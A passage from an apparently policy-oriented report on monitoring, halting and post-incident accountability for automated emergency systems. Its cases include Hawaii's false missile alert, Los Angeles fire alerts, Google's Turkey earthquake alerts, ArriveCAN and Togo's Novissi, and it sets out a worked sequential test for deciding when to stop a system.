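Sometimes the most important part of the record is what people did. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, zones east of Lake Avenue got several evacuation alerts, but those to the west got none until nearly 3:30 a.m. GovTech reports that all 17 deaths from the Eaton fire occurred on the west side. An executive of Genasys, which supplies the county's alert software, said of the missing alerts that "we know it wasn't technology". The company has an obvious interest in saying so. A record of when people requested and sent each alert would help confirm or refute the claim.

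An operator can use a complete log to calculate what share of alerts were false, what share of real events the system missed, and how long each step took. Timing the steps separately helps to locate a delay. Another Genasys executive said alerts took an average of five and a half minutes, and at most 14, to get from the county to people's phones, a delay the county would miss if it timed only its own staff.

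The operator should also calculate these figures for each group of people, since an average can improve while some people get worse service. *Why Emergency Management’s AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements*, an opinion article in Disaster Recovery Journal, describes a hypothetical ambulance service whose software shortens the average response time but lengthens it in a poor district where waits were already the longest. If the service later retrained the software on its own records, the long waits would look normal.

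### When outcomes arrive late or never

Outcomes are the hardest part of the log to fill in. If a family leaves after a fire warning and the house survives, the warning may have been false, or firefighters may have stopped the fire. Families rejected by an aid program may move away before anyone visits them. An ambulance service may never learn what the hospital diagnosed.

Other outcomes take time to appear. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model that predicts whether a patient will die or enter hospital within 90 days, so staff can't fully judge a prediction until three months have passed. In an epidemic, the first wave could be over by then.

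While they wait, operators can watch for early signals. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends tracking the model's risk scores, confidence and inputs, and periodically checking it against new cases. If a call-triage program normally rates 10% of callers as urgent but rates 25% that way one morning, either the callers or the program has changed. Other signals include staff overruling the software more often and growing disagreement between two models. None of these signals proves that the system has become less accurate.

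In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) examined whether signals of this kind would have revealed the pandemic's effect on a hospital model. Using records from seven Toronto hospitals, they trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then ran data from 2019 and 2020 through it as if it were in use. Their monitor compared the model's outputs from the latest 14 days with older ones and did not require data on which patients had died.

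The monitor detected a shift in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. When the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, they found no shift, so a long comparison period can hide a short change. They also detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model became worse at predicting deaths among patients with respiratory diseases. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation on old records, and the best version of the monitor used 1,000 hospital stays for each check, which a small service may not have. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* also found that detection depends heavily on sample size.

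An early signal is therefore mainly a reason to check some real cases quickly. An aid agency could phone 30 families a day, chosen at random from those the system accepted and those it rejected, and learn within hours whether those decisions were correct.

### A test that runs case by case

Suppose the agency accepts an error rate of 2% but wants to stop the program if the rate has risen to 6%. A single batch of 100 cases is weak evidence, because it has about a one-in-seven chance of containing four or more errors if the rate is still 2%, and about the same chance of containing three or fewer if the rate has risen to 6%.

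A sequential test lets the agency check the evidence after every case and stop the system as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test repeated every day would produce too many false stops, because each check is another chance for bad luck to look like a fault. The limits in a sequential test account for these repeated checks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method in the 1940s.

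1. Choose the acceptable and unacceptable error rates and the tolerable risk of each mistake. Here the rates are 2% and 6%, with a 5% chance of stopping a program that is still fine and a 10% chance of clearing one that has got worse.
2. Start with a score of 1.
3. After each error, multiply the score by 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. After each correct result, multiply it by 0.94 / 0.98, or about 0.96. The score is how many times more likely the results so far would be at a 6% error rate than at 2%.
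4. If the score reaches 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, stop the program. If it falls to 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, conclude that the rate is still acceptable and start again at 1. Otherwise, check another case.

Staff don't need to do this arithmetic during a crisis. The agency can do it in advance and print the rule on a card: stop the program if the third error comes within the first 12 cases, the fourth within the first 40 or the fifth within the first 67. The program passes if the first 55 results are all correct.

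Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so the average length of the test can be calculated from the average gain per case. An error adds 1.0986 to the logarithm of the score, and a correct result subtracts 0.0417. At a 6% error rate, the average gain per case is 0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267. The test ends at the upper limit (logarithm 2.89) nine times in ten and at the lower limit (logarithm −2.25) one time in ten, so the average end point is 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.0267 gives about 89 cases. The true average is somewhat higher, because the last error usually carries the score past the limit. A test with a fixed sample size would need nearly 200 cases.

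Checking 89 cases takes three days at 30 a day but about three months at one a day, which is longer than many emergencies last.

The result also requires that the checked cases be a random sample and that errors with a common cause count once, since one broken gauge can produce ten misses in a night. Detection takes longer if the error rate rises partway through a round, when the score is already low. At an error rate of 2%, a round takes about 106 cases on average and has a 5% chance of ending in a false stop, so an agency that checks 30 cases a day should expect a false stop roughly every ten weeks.

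Small groups need extra checks. If one family in 50 speaks a minority language, a random sample of 30 families a day will take about five months to include 89 such families. The agency can shorten the wait by telephoning a larger share of them.

The test is useless for rare disasters. A city that has a major earthquake every 30 years would need nearly 2,700 years to record 89 of them. Small earthquakes are more common, but a system's performance in them is a poor guide to how it will perform in a disaster like the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, when Google's phone alerts failed most people.

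### Replaying past disasters and simulating new ones

For rare events, the main alternative is to replay a past disaster, as the Red Cross could do with Typhoon Phanfone. The recorded data should arrive at the original speed, with the same gaps and errors. An operator can run the replay again after every software update to check whether a change that improved ordinary forecasts made the system worse in a catastrophe.

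A model may do well in a replay of a past disaster only because its developers trained it on that disaster. They should keep some past events out of the training data, although losing even a few matters when there are only 27 typhoons to learn from, as there were for the Red Cross algorithm in the Philippines. A replay also can't show how people would respond to a different warning, and the town may have changed since the disaster.

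Engineers can use simulation to test a system on events that have not happened yet, for example by moving a storm's track, raising a river's level or disconnecting some of the sensors. But a hundred variations on one typhoon are much weaker evidence than a hundred different typhoons, because the variations share whatever was unusual about the original.

The false Nevada earthquake alert of December 2025 suggests that engineers may learn more from simulating random combinations of everyday faults than from simulating an elaborate scenario. According to USGS, three of the five seismometers gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise, which is common in towns. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they were not enough. Testing each fault separately might have found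 no problem.

### What monitoring found in hospitals during COVID-19

Hospitals are a good source of evidence because they use prediction models every day and record what happens to their patients. The pandemic changed their patient population within weeks.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined a widely used model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43% over that period, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

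People using the system, rather than a statistical monitor, detected the problem. A daily chart of the share of patients with alerts might have revealed it earlier, since that share had already reached 15% across the 24 hospitals in the third week. The total number of alerts would have been less useful because it barely changed in the first two weeks, while the hospitals were emptying.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and may have needed more alerts. The pause could still have been right, because nurses in a crowded ward can respond to only so many alerts, even if all of them are correct.

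In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) had outcome data for more than five million veterans a year. Among patients whom the Veterans Health Administration's model ranked in the top tenth for risk, 18.3% of those with scores from 2016 died or entered hospital within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those with scores from 2020. This drop amounted to 18,288 more false positives.

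Precision fell, but this does not show that the model had got worse at ranking patients. The share of veterans who died or were admitted fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and a rule that always flags a tenth of patients must then flag more people wrongly. The model identified about 48% of these veterans in both years. The pandemic can't explain all of the fall in precision, because precision was already down to 15.7% for scores from December 2019, and most of the following 90 days came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The researchers did their analysis between 2023 and 2024, too late to help anyone in 2020.

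A model can also stay accurate when its patients change. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital's blood culture management tool for a year from October 2021. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the tool's training data, but the tool's accuracy stayed within the limits set for signalling a fault. A rule that stopped a system whenever its inputs changed might have shut down this tool while it was still working.

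This is good evidence that automated systems behave differently in a crisis and that simple measurements can reveal the change. There is much less evidence that monitoring has caught such changes in time. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, found after three workshops and a literature review that people still repeatedly ask for guidance on monitoring AI systems in use.

### A city that logged every recommendation

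*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a municipal pilot of software that uses a language model to tell residents, volunteers and officials what to do in floods and heatwaves. City staff had asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. In response, the software logged every recommendation with the time, model version and data sources. Staff rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5 on average.

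That is a reason for other cities to try such a log, since staff may ignore software they don't trust. But it doesn't show that the log caught faults; people may trust a poor system because its records are tidy. Lim, who developed the system and is the report's only author, gives no count of errors that staff found through the log.

The evaluation also compared groups and found that only 63% of older people carried out the recommended action within 15 minutes, compared with 78% of participants overall. Interviews suggested that unfamiliar terms and difficulty finding shelters were the reasons. The figure for older people rose to 71% with simpler words and pictures, and to 75% when step-by-step directions to shelters were added. The overall average alone would have hidden this problem, though the exact percentages are uncertain because the main user study had only 52 participants.

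Lim's system also limits the damage before anyone has diagnosed a fault. It sends a new message to no more than 20% of the people at risk in the first two minutes, and it has to retract or correct a message within three minutes if the estimated risk drops below a set level. A person must approve citywide sirens. The 20% limit would make sense for a heatwave, but it could be dangerous in a flash flood because at least four-fifths of the people at risk would wait two minutes or more for the message. In an earthquake, that delay would make the warning useless to them.

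### Why Hawaii's correction took 38 minutes

A system that can withdraw its own message in three minutes would have helped in Hawaii on the morning of 13 January 2018, when the state's emergency agency mistakenly told the public that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency was holding a drill, but the recording that started it included the words "this is not a drill", and the officer at the terminal believed them. The officer chose the live alert from a menu that also listed the test alerts, then confirmed it through a prompt that was the same for both. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the timeline from a federal investigation.

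| Minutes after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert is live |
| 2 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 3 | The director confirms with the US military's Pacific Command that there is no missile |
| 5 | Staff cancel further transmission |
| 13 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
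| 20 | Staff meet to discuss a correction through phone alerts and broadcasts |
| 23 | They telephone FEMA, which runs the national alert gateway |
| 24 | An official starts to prepare the correction |
| 38 | The correction goes out |

The agency detected the error almost at once and sent a stop command after five minutes. But the command only stopped equipment from repeating the alert. It did not remove the message from anyone's phone or announce that there was no missile. For the next eight minutes, staff mostly telephoned county agencies and broadcasters, while calls from worried residents jammed the agency's lines.

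Getting permission took very little of the 38 minutes. Staff reached FEMA on the second attempt, and everyone on the call agreed on the correct type of message within 45 seconds. But it took 20 minutes for anyone to discuss a correction through the original channels, and 14 minutes to prepare and send it. Nobody had planned for a false alert, so staff had no procedure or prepared text. The agency has since written a correction template.

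The agency also now requires two officers to approve every alert and test. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that this would have prevented the mistake, because the officer at the terminal was the only one who thought the threat was real. The second approval should take only seconds if both officers are in the room. If one of them is away when a real missile is coming, the requirement could block the warning, so the agency needs a rule for an officer who is alone.

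### The mistaken evacuation alerts in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County corrected a mistaken alert faster. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, it sent nearly 10 million people an evacuation warning meant for those near the Kenneth fire. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) reports that staff cancelled the warning in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later.

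The Genasys software failed to pass on the map of the target area, possibly because of a network fault, and did not warn staff that it was missing. Without a map, the alert went to the whole county. A safer design would block any alert with no target area until somebody confirmed that it was for everyone. Genasys has since added a warning of this kind.

Phones kept receiving alerts through Thursday and Friday after the software was stopped, some in the middle of the night, although the alert system showed no active messages. The county at first blamed mobile phone towers coming back into service. Garcia's office attributes the repeats to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers, which might have let phones recognise duplicates. Whatever the cause, the county could stop new messages but not those already in the phone networks.

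On Friday night Los Angeles County stopped using Genasys for local emergency alerts and switched to the state's system. In its announcement, the county also urged residents to sign up for a separate call, text and email service, and said sheriff's deputies were notifying people who had to leave at once (Los Angeles County, 2025). Under the temporary arrangement, county staff chose the area and the wording, and the state's warning centre sent the alert, according to the county's letter to Congress (Los Angeles County, 2025). The extra step may have slowed some alerts, but nobody has published timings.

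The switch had to preserve an alert service that people urgently needed. Kevin McGowan, Los Angeles County's emergency director, said alerts had helped evacuate hundreds of thousands of people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *After faulty cell alerts during fire emergency, L.A. County overhauls its system* (2025). Experts in the same article warned that faulty alerts could lead people to distrust the next one.

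The county had sent dozens of other alerts that month without incident, so a test that counts every error equally would not have stopped the software after one mistake. Operators therefore need a second rule for severe errors, such as an immediate halt if any message goes to ten times as many people as intended.

The county returned to Genasys on 30 January, after the company had added safeguards and tested its software. The company still had not reproduced the fault. Waiting for a full explanation might have kept the county on borrowed software indefinitely, and the county's later alerts went out without error. But the company had tested its own software, and KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* found that the county's outside review of its fire alerts omitted the faulty alert. An independent test of the new safeguard, with the map deliberately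 missing, would have been a sounder basis for the restart.

### Norway's contact-tracing app

In Norway, a regulator pressed for the contact-tracing app Smittestopp to be stopped. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health launched the app on 16 April 2020. It recorded users' locations by GPS and their contacts by Bluetooth, and uploaded both to a central store. The institute was testing the alerts in only three municipalities but collected data from users everywhere, according to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021).

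In June 2020 Norway's data protection authority gave notice of a temporary ban on the country's Covid-19 contact tracing app. According to *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (European Data Protection Board, 2020), it did so because only about 14% of people aged 16 or over used the app, infections were rare, and the institute had not justified collecting GPS data. The institute had until 23 June to reply, but on 15 June it announced that it would suspend the app and delete the data.

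The Norwegian Institute of Public Health disagreed with the decision. In its *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020), director Camilla Stoltenberg argued that the halt would delay development and leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. The institute also lost a source of information on how far apart people were staying.

Both sides agreed that there were too few infections to show whether the app alerted the right people. Waiting would not have solved this while infections stayed low. The sequential test has the same problem when only one case a day is checked. When there isn't yet enough evidence to show that a system is useful, the decision whether to stop it depends on who has to prove what. The regulator put the burden of proof on the institute because the app was already intruding on people's privacy.

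At first, the halt probably led to few extra infections, because the virus was rare and users in most of the country were not getting alerts anyway. A long gap was riskier, because infections could rise again and Norway had no second app ready. The health ministry did not commission a replacement until October, and the new app launched on 21 December, about six months after the halt. It reused Danish code and kept its records on users' phones. Since building it took less than three months, an earlier decision to replace the first app could have made the gap much shorter.

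### Who may stop a system, and what takes over

Users are often the first to notice a fault. Nurses noticed the excess sepsis alerts, and in Hawaii an officer learned of the error from their own phone. An operator should therefore name a person on every shift who can act on such reports without calling a meeting. That person should be able to stop the system, limit it to one district, or limit it to suggestions that staff must approve. A regulator or oversight board needs a separate power to stop the system, because an operator may be reluctant to admit that its system has failed.

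Restarting a system is usually less urgent than stopping it, as long as something else is doing its work. The restart can wait until someone other than the supplier has checked the repair.

A good replacement also makes it reasonable to stop on weaker evidence. In an invented example, a system saves 10 lives a day if it works and causes 10 deaths a day if it is faulty, and *p* is the chance that it is faulty. Continuing to use it saves 10 − 20*p* lives a day on average. If nothing takes its place, stopping saves nobody, so stopping is better only when *p* is above 50%. If an older system can save 8 lives a day, stopping is better whenever *p* is above 10%. By this reasoning, Los Angeles County was right to switch before it understood the fault, because the state's system could do almost the same job.

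The operator can set the sequential test's stopping limit according to whether a good replacement is ready. If one is, the operator might accept a 20% chance of a false stop instead of 5%. This lowers the limit from 18 to 4.5 and the average number of cases needed to detect a 6% error rate from about 89 to about 43. If there is no replacement, the operator should keep the limit at 18 and reduce the system's scope while checking more cases.

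Staff should practise the whole procedure, including the correction to the public. In Hawaii, staff cancelled the false alert after five minutes but took another 33 to send the correction. A drill that ended at the cancellation would not have measured that second delay.

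## Explaining failures and giving redress after the event

Nobody has time to judge an earthquake alert before the shaking starts, and an off switch cannot help when the system fails to send a warning. Most of the accountability for such a system therefore has to come afterwards. Someone has to keep records, an investigator has to be able to see them, and the public needs an explanation. People harmed by the system also need redress, and someone has to check that the repairs work.

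### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

Google runs Android Earthquake Alerts in nearly 100 countries, using the motion sensors in ordinary phones. Google engineer Stogaitis (2025) explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that a phone lying still sends a signal and a rough location to Google's server when its sensor picks up a possible P-wave. The server compares signals from many phones to estimate the earthquake's location and size. It can then send two kinds of alert. "Be Aware", for light shaking, is an ordinary notification. "Take Action", for stronger shaking, covers the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

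At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey. Google's Android alert system first estimated the magnitude at 4.5, after 7.1 seconds, and its highest estimate was 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent only 469 Take Action alerts, although 10 million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Google also sent a quieter alert to another half a million people, but it would not have woken someone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

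The system also underestimated a magnitude 7.5 earthquake later that day. It sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

Nobody knows how many of the people who died would have been saved by a warning. Many were asleep in buildings that collapsed, and in Google's surveys only 28% of people who got a Take Action alert dropped, took cover and held on. But with 10 million people in range, even a small benefit to each could have saved many lives.

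The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* describes three problems that Google later found. The system analysed too little data because it stopped updating its estimate after 10 seconds, and a large earthquake can keep growing for longer. It also included too many phones with unreliable readings. Finally, the Be Aware alerts made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake. Google extended the 10 seconds to 30, became more selective about which phones it included and turned off the vibration.

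Its researchers then ran the first earthquake through the new software. The estimate began at 4.6 and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds, and the system generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. This was a fairly easy test, because they had changed the software after studying that earthquake. Even then, many people near the epicentre would probably have had little or no warning, because the damaging S-wave travels at roughly two miles a second and would have covered nearly 50 miles before the estimate reached 7.4.

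### An explanation after 29 months

The first public evidence of the failure came from journalists. By July 2023, BBC reporters had visited three cities, spoken to hundreds of people and found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake. Android Authority's *Android's earthquake alerts may have failed in Turkey* (2023) reports that Micah Berman, a Google product lead, insisted that the system had worked and suggested that users might have been paying attention to other things. Google supplied a list of 13 social media posts. Only one mentioned an alert before the first earthquake, and its author was not sure. Google also cited user surveys but would not share the details.

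Google said it had sent alerts to millions of people before the first earthquake, according to PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*. Google later released figures of about half a million for that earthquake and nearly four million for the second, so the company may have confused the two.

The BBC's interviews were a good reason to demand Google's records, even though the reporters did not choose people at random. If one person in 50 had received a loud alarm, the chance of finding none among 300 people chosen at random would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

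The admission came in July 2025, 29 months after the disaster, in the *Science* paper *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025). Google's announcement of the paper described three earthquakes in which the alerts had worked and did not mention the failure.

The USGS took 40 days to publish a preliminary explanation of its false alert in Nevada. The fault in Google's system may have been harder to diagnose, but the company could presumably have counted its Take Action alerts within days and published the number before explaining it.

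The delay mattered even if Google repaired the software quickly, because for more than two years any government deciding whether to build its own warning system had the wrong information about how Google's performed in a catastrophe. Harold Tobin, who directs an earthquake-monitoring network in the north-western United States, worries that governments may decide not to build their own systems because Google has one.

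Several bodies could have demanded an answer sooner. Turkey's government had the clearest reason to ask, and it could probably have required Google to show it the records as a condition of continuing to send alerts. The US Congress could have called Google's executives to testify. Any other government whose citizens relied on the same software could also have asked. But Google owns the system, and none of these bodies had a clear duty to investigate. The BBC questioned Google as Bovens expects a forum to do, but it had no power to make the company answer.

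### Whether the repair worked

The repaired system had a large public test on 24 June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela. More than 11.4 million users got an alert between a few seconds and two minutes before the most destructive waves, according to TechNews' *Android 地震警報系統又立功，委內瑞拉千萬人提前收到警告* (2026). In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, a scientist who works on the system for Google, pointed to hundreds of videos posted online, some of which show an alert arriving 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking.

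This is much better than anything reporters found in Turkey, but videos of alerts can't show how many people the system missed. Mousavi acknowledges that Google's built-in survey has the same limitation, because it reaches only people who received an alert. The limitation also applies to the company's finding that 85% of 1.5 million respondents considered their alerts very helpful.

*Can Google predict earthquakes?* (The Week, 2026) reports that screenshots of one Venezuelan alert showed a magnitude of 6.2. That may have been an early estimate that the system soon raised, or the software may still underestimate very large earthquakes. Google could settle the question by publishing how many people were in the area of strong shaking and how many of them got a Take Action alert in time. It had not published such figures for the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar when The Decoder reported on the Turkish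 failure.

### How Canada told thousands of travellers to quarantine

ArriveCAN was an app that collected health information from people entering Canada during the pandemic and worked out whether they had to quarantine. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) describes a fault in version 3.0. If iPhone users saved a partly completed form and came back to it later, the app did not calculate whether they were exempt from quarantine and left the answer at its default of "false". About 10,200 exempt travellers then received instructions to quarantine, with a warning that they could face fines of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars.

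A border officer was supposed to check anyone the app did not clear. But the officers used a separate program, which correctly showed these travellers as exempt and did not display the app's answer. The officers saw nothing to change, so the wrong answer stayed in the file. The app later sent the instructions automatically, and the health officials who made follow-up calls to travellers had the same wrong information. An official assessment in 2021 had rated the app's likely impact at 2 on a scale of 1 to 4, partly because officers were expected to catch such mistakes.

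The privacy commissioner concluded that a system like this should never act against someone by default. An identifiable official should have to confirm the decision before it takes effect.

| Days after release | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The border agency releases version 3.0 on 28 June 2022 |
| 16 | The agency identifies the fault from travellers' complaints |
| 22 | It releases a corrected version |
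| 28 | The public health agency emails the affected travellers |
| 336 | The border agency corrects its own records |

The quarantine lasted 14 days, so a traveller who arrived on the first day and obeyed would have finished it before the agency found the fault. Anyone who arrived in the first two weeks would have finished by the time the email came.

Some staff could already recognise the problem. Since at least April 2022, the agency's contact page had offered a form for vaccinated people who received quarantine notices by mistake. From May, telephone staff told affected callers to ignore the notices, but this helped only those who called.

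The border agency argued that it could not have found the fault by watching the app's results, because the fault affected only 0.5% of submissions, and the commissioner accepted this. A daily count of complaints about this problem would have been more sensitive. The fault affected about 460 travellers a day, so if one in 20 had complained (an invented rate), the agency would have received 23 extra complaints about it each day.

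The agency also cited the emergency in its defence. It had released 177 versions in two and a half years to keep up with changing rules. The commissioner agreed that some latitude might be reasonable early in a crisis, but not two years into it, and noted that the agency had not linked the error to any urgent rule change. The agency had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate.

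In February 2023 the agency refused to correct the false entries, saying it no longer used the data and would delete them after two years anyway. On 30 May, the day the commissioner's report went to Parliament, the agency announced that it had corrected them. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the corrections after the recommendation alone had failed to.

### Missing tests and deleted messages

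Parliament separately ordered an audit of the app. The Auditor General of Canada's *Report 1—ArriveCAN* (2024) examined the 25 releases that made major changes. For 12 of them, the auditors found no evidence that the agency had completed user testing. Test results were incomplete for another 10 and complete for only three. Until July 2021, the border and public health agencies had no formal agreement on their responsibilities, and each thought the other should have set up the project's management.

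The border agency told the privacy commissioner that it had run more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0 and over 2,700 repeat tests of older features. Evidently none caught the fault in saving and reopening a form. The agency later added 100 tests of that feature. A smaller set of tests built around the worst possible mistakes, such as a wrongful quarantine, might have been more useful than thousands of general ones.

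Investigators then lost some of the evidence. The ArriveCAN team had used Slack, a messaging service, with separate channels for subjects such as bugs and release testing. In May 2023, while the audit was still under way, the border agency permanently deleted the whole workspace. The Information Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Border Services Agency (Re), 2026 OIC 46* (2026) found that nobody had reviewed the messages first and that no backup existed. The agency had also failed to search Slack when handling six earlier requests for information.

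The information commissioner found nothing to support a separate allegation that a senior official had destroyed emails. The agency says Slack held only temporary messages and copies of documents stored elsewhere, but nobody can now check whether that is true. An automatic ban on deletion from the day an inquiry begins would have preserved the Slack records without slowing the emergency work, at little more than the cost of keeping the account open.

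As redress, the travellers mainly received an email and, much later, a corrected record. A law firm has sought more through a proposed class action (CTV News, *ArriveCan technical issues violated Charter rights, alleges new class-action application*). Lawsuits are slow, and each traveller's loss may be small.

The government could instead have paid a fixed sum without waiting for anyone to sue, since it already had a list of the 10,200 people affected. At a hypothetical rate of 100 Canadian dollars for each of the 14 days, paying all of them would cost about 14 million, just under a quarter of the 59.5 million that the Auditor General of Canada estimated for the app. Some of the money would go to people who had ignored the notices, but checking who had stayed home would be difficult and expensive. A bill of that size would also give the next agency a reason to test its software properly.

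### Measuring whom Novissi left out

In aid programmes, the harm usually falls on people who receive nothing and may not know why. Togo launched Novissi in April 2020 to pay people about $10 every two weeks during the pandemic. The government had no register of poor households, so it first paid informal workers identified from the voter roll. To expand into the countryside, it chose the 100 poorest cantons (small districts) using wealth estimates based partly on satellite images. A machine-learning model then ranked phone subscribers in those cantons by poverty, which it estimated from their phone use.

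*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) measured how many poor people the model missed. The researchers surveyed 8,915 subscribers in those cantons by telephone and estimated each one's poverty from the answers. The programme could afford to pay 29% of people there, so the researchers counted the poorest 29% in the survey as the people who should have been paid. The exclusion error is the share of this group that the model would have rejected.

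The model missed 53% of the people it was meant to find, a lower share than any other method available to the government. The other methods would have missed between 59% and 78%, and a lottery about 70%. The original occupation rule was the worst of them, so in these cantons it would have done worse than a lottery. In a programme with 60,000 recipients, an error of 53% means missing about 32,000 of the intended people and paying the same number of less poor people instead.

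Some of these errors may be measurement errors, because the survey-based poverty estimate captured only about 48% of the variation in household consumption. The survey also left out people without phones, who could not receive the payments. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the poor had no phone, the model and the phone requirement together would exclude 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.53, or about 62% of them.

The error rate also changes over time. In the study, precision (the share of selected people who were actually poor) fell by 10% to 14% when the model or phone data were about 18 months old. A programme therefore has to repeat the survey if it keeps the same model for long.

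### Giving excluded people a way back

A survey like this shows how many people a programme has missed, but it does not find all of them, so the programme also needs a complaint route. The average accuracy of Novissi's decisions is much clearer than how a rejected subscriber could challenge one.

Because the model combines many details of a person's phone use, a rejected farmer has no practical way to argue that one of them is wrong. It would be easier for a complaint process to let the farmer dispute the conclusion by answering the same household questions the researchers used to check the model. A person would then decide from the answers. People without phones would need an office or a visiting worker to take their complaints.

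Appeals also need money. If a programme has already promised its whole budget, it can add one family only by removing another. Novissi could have kept back 6,000 of its 60,000 places for appeals and released the unused ones after a month. That reserve would have been far too small for the 32,000 people wrongly left out, and it would have delayed payments to some families who qualified at the start. But without any reserve, a family that wins its appeal might receive an apology and no payment.

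When payments are small, a programme can pay first and check later. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and half turn out not to qualify. Giving each of them one $10 payment straight away would waste about $5,000. Making them all wait for a decision would leave the other 500 without money they were entitled to when their families might be short of food.

### Whether inquiries change practice

The HHS Office of Inspector General made six recommendations after auditing American COVID-19 tests, and the FDA agreed with all of them. The office has since published what happened to each one.

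| Recommendation to the FDA | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Set up formal channels with laboratories for emergencies | Implemented; closed April 2024 |
| Improve the help available to test developers | Implemented; closed April 2025 |
| Prepare application templates for new diseases | Not implemented; closed September 2025 |
| Expand a tracking platform to handle emergency applications | Not implemented; closed September 2025 |
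| Review the guidance on emergency applications | Implemented; closed March 2026 |
| Work with other agencies on lessons for a national testing strategy | Implemented; closed March 2026 |

Four out of six is a reasonable result, although the last two took more than three years to close. The new channels with laboratories address one of the most damaging failures of February 2020, when the FDA did not know how few laboratories were using the CDC's test. The missing templates are a loss because developers would need them most in the first days of an outbreak, when reviewers have the least time to write them.

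"Implemented" means only that the auditors accepted what the FDA had done. Whether the changes will work may remain unknown until the next epidemic.

GAO made a separate recommendation about when to allow unreviewed tests. The FDA responded in draft guidance from May 2024, where it listed the factors it would consider before allowing them and promised to review any such policy periodically. GAO had asked for a condition for ending the policy, which is stronger than a promise to review it.

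In these cases, organisations changed software much faster than they changed records or procedures. Canada's border agency fixed the app's code six days after finding the fault but took another ten months to correct the data. Google repaired its detection software before publicly explaining why the repair was needed. Part of the reason may be that engineers can often fix code without admitting fault or getting another agency to agree.

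A public list of recommendations makes it harder for an agency to agree to a change and then quietly drop it. The list would be more useful if the agency also had to publish its reasons for each refusal, since there may have been a good argument against the new tracking platform.

### What incident records show

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for similar patterns in 480 failures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm. The failures date from 2020 to 2026 and come from many fields, not just emergencies. Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators found 95% of them, while operators found only 24 through their own monitoring.

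In 77.1% of cases, the researchers found no evidence of the kind of monitoring that the EU's AI Act will require of high-risk systems. Operators at least partly withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of cases, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

Among failures that operators found themselves, 87.5% met the monitoring standard at least partly, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders found. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison is partly circular. The researchers counted how a failure was detected as one sign of monitoring, so a failure that the operator detected was likely to pass almost by definition.

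The other figures also have limitations. The researchers searched public reports for keywords, so monitoring that nobody wrote about would count as missing. Faults that operators find and fix quietly may never appear in the database, which would overstate the importance of outsiders. The AI Act's monitoring rule did not yet apply, so the cases were not breaches of it.

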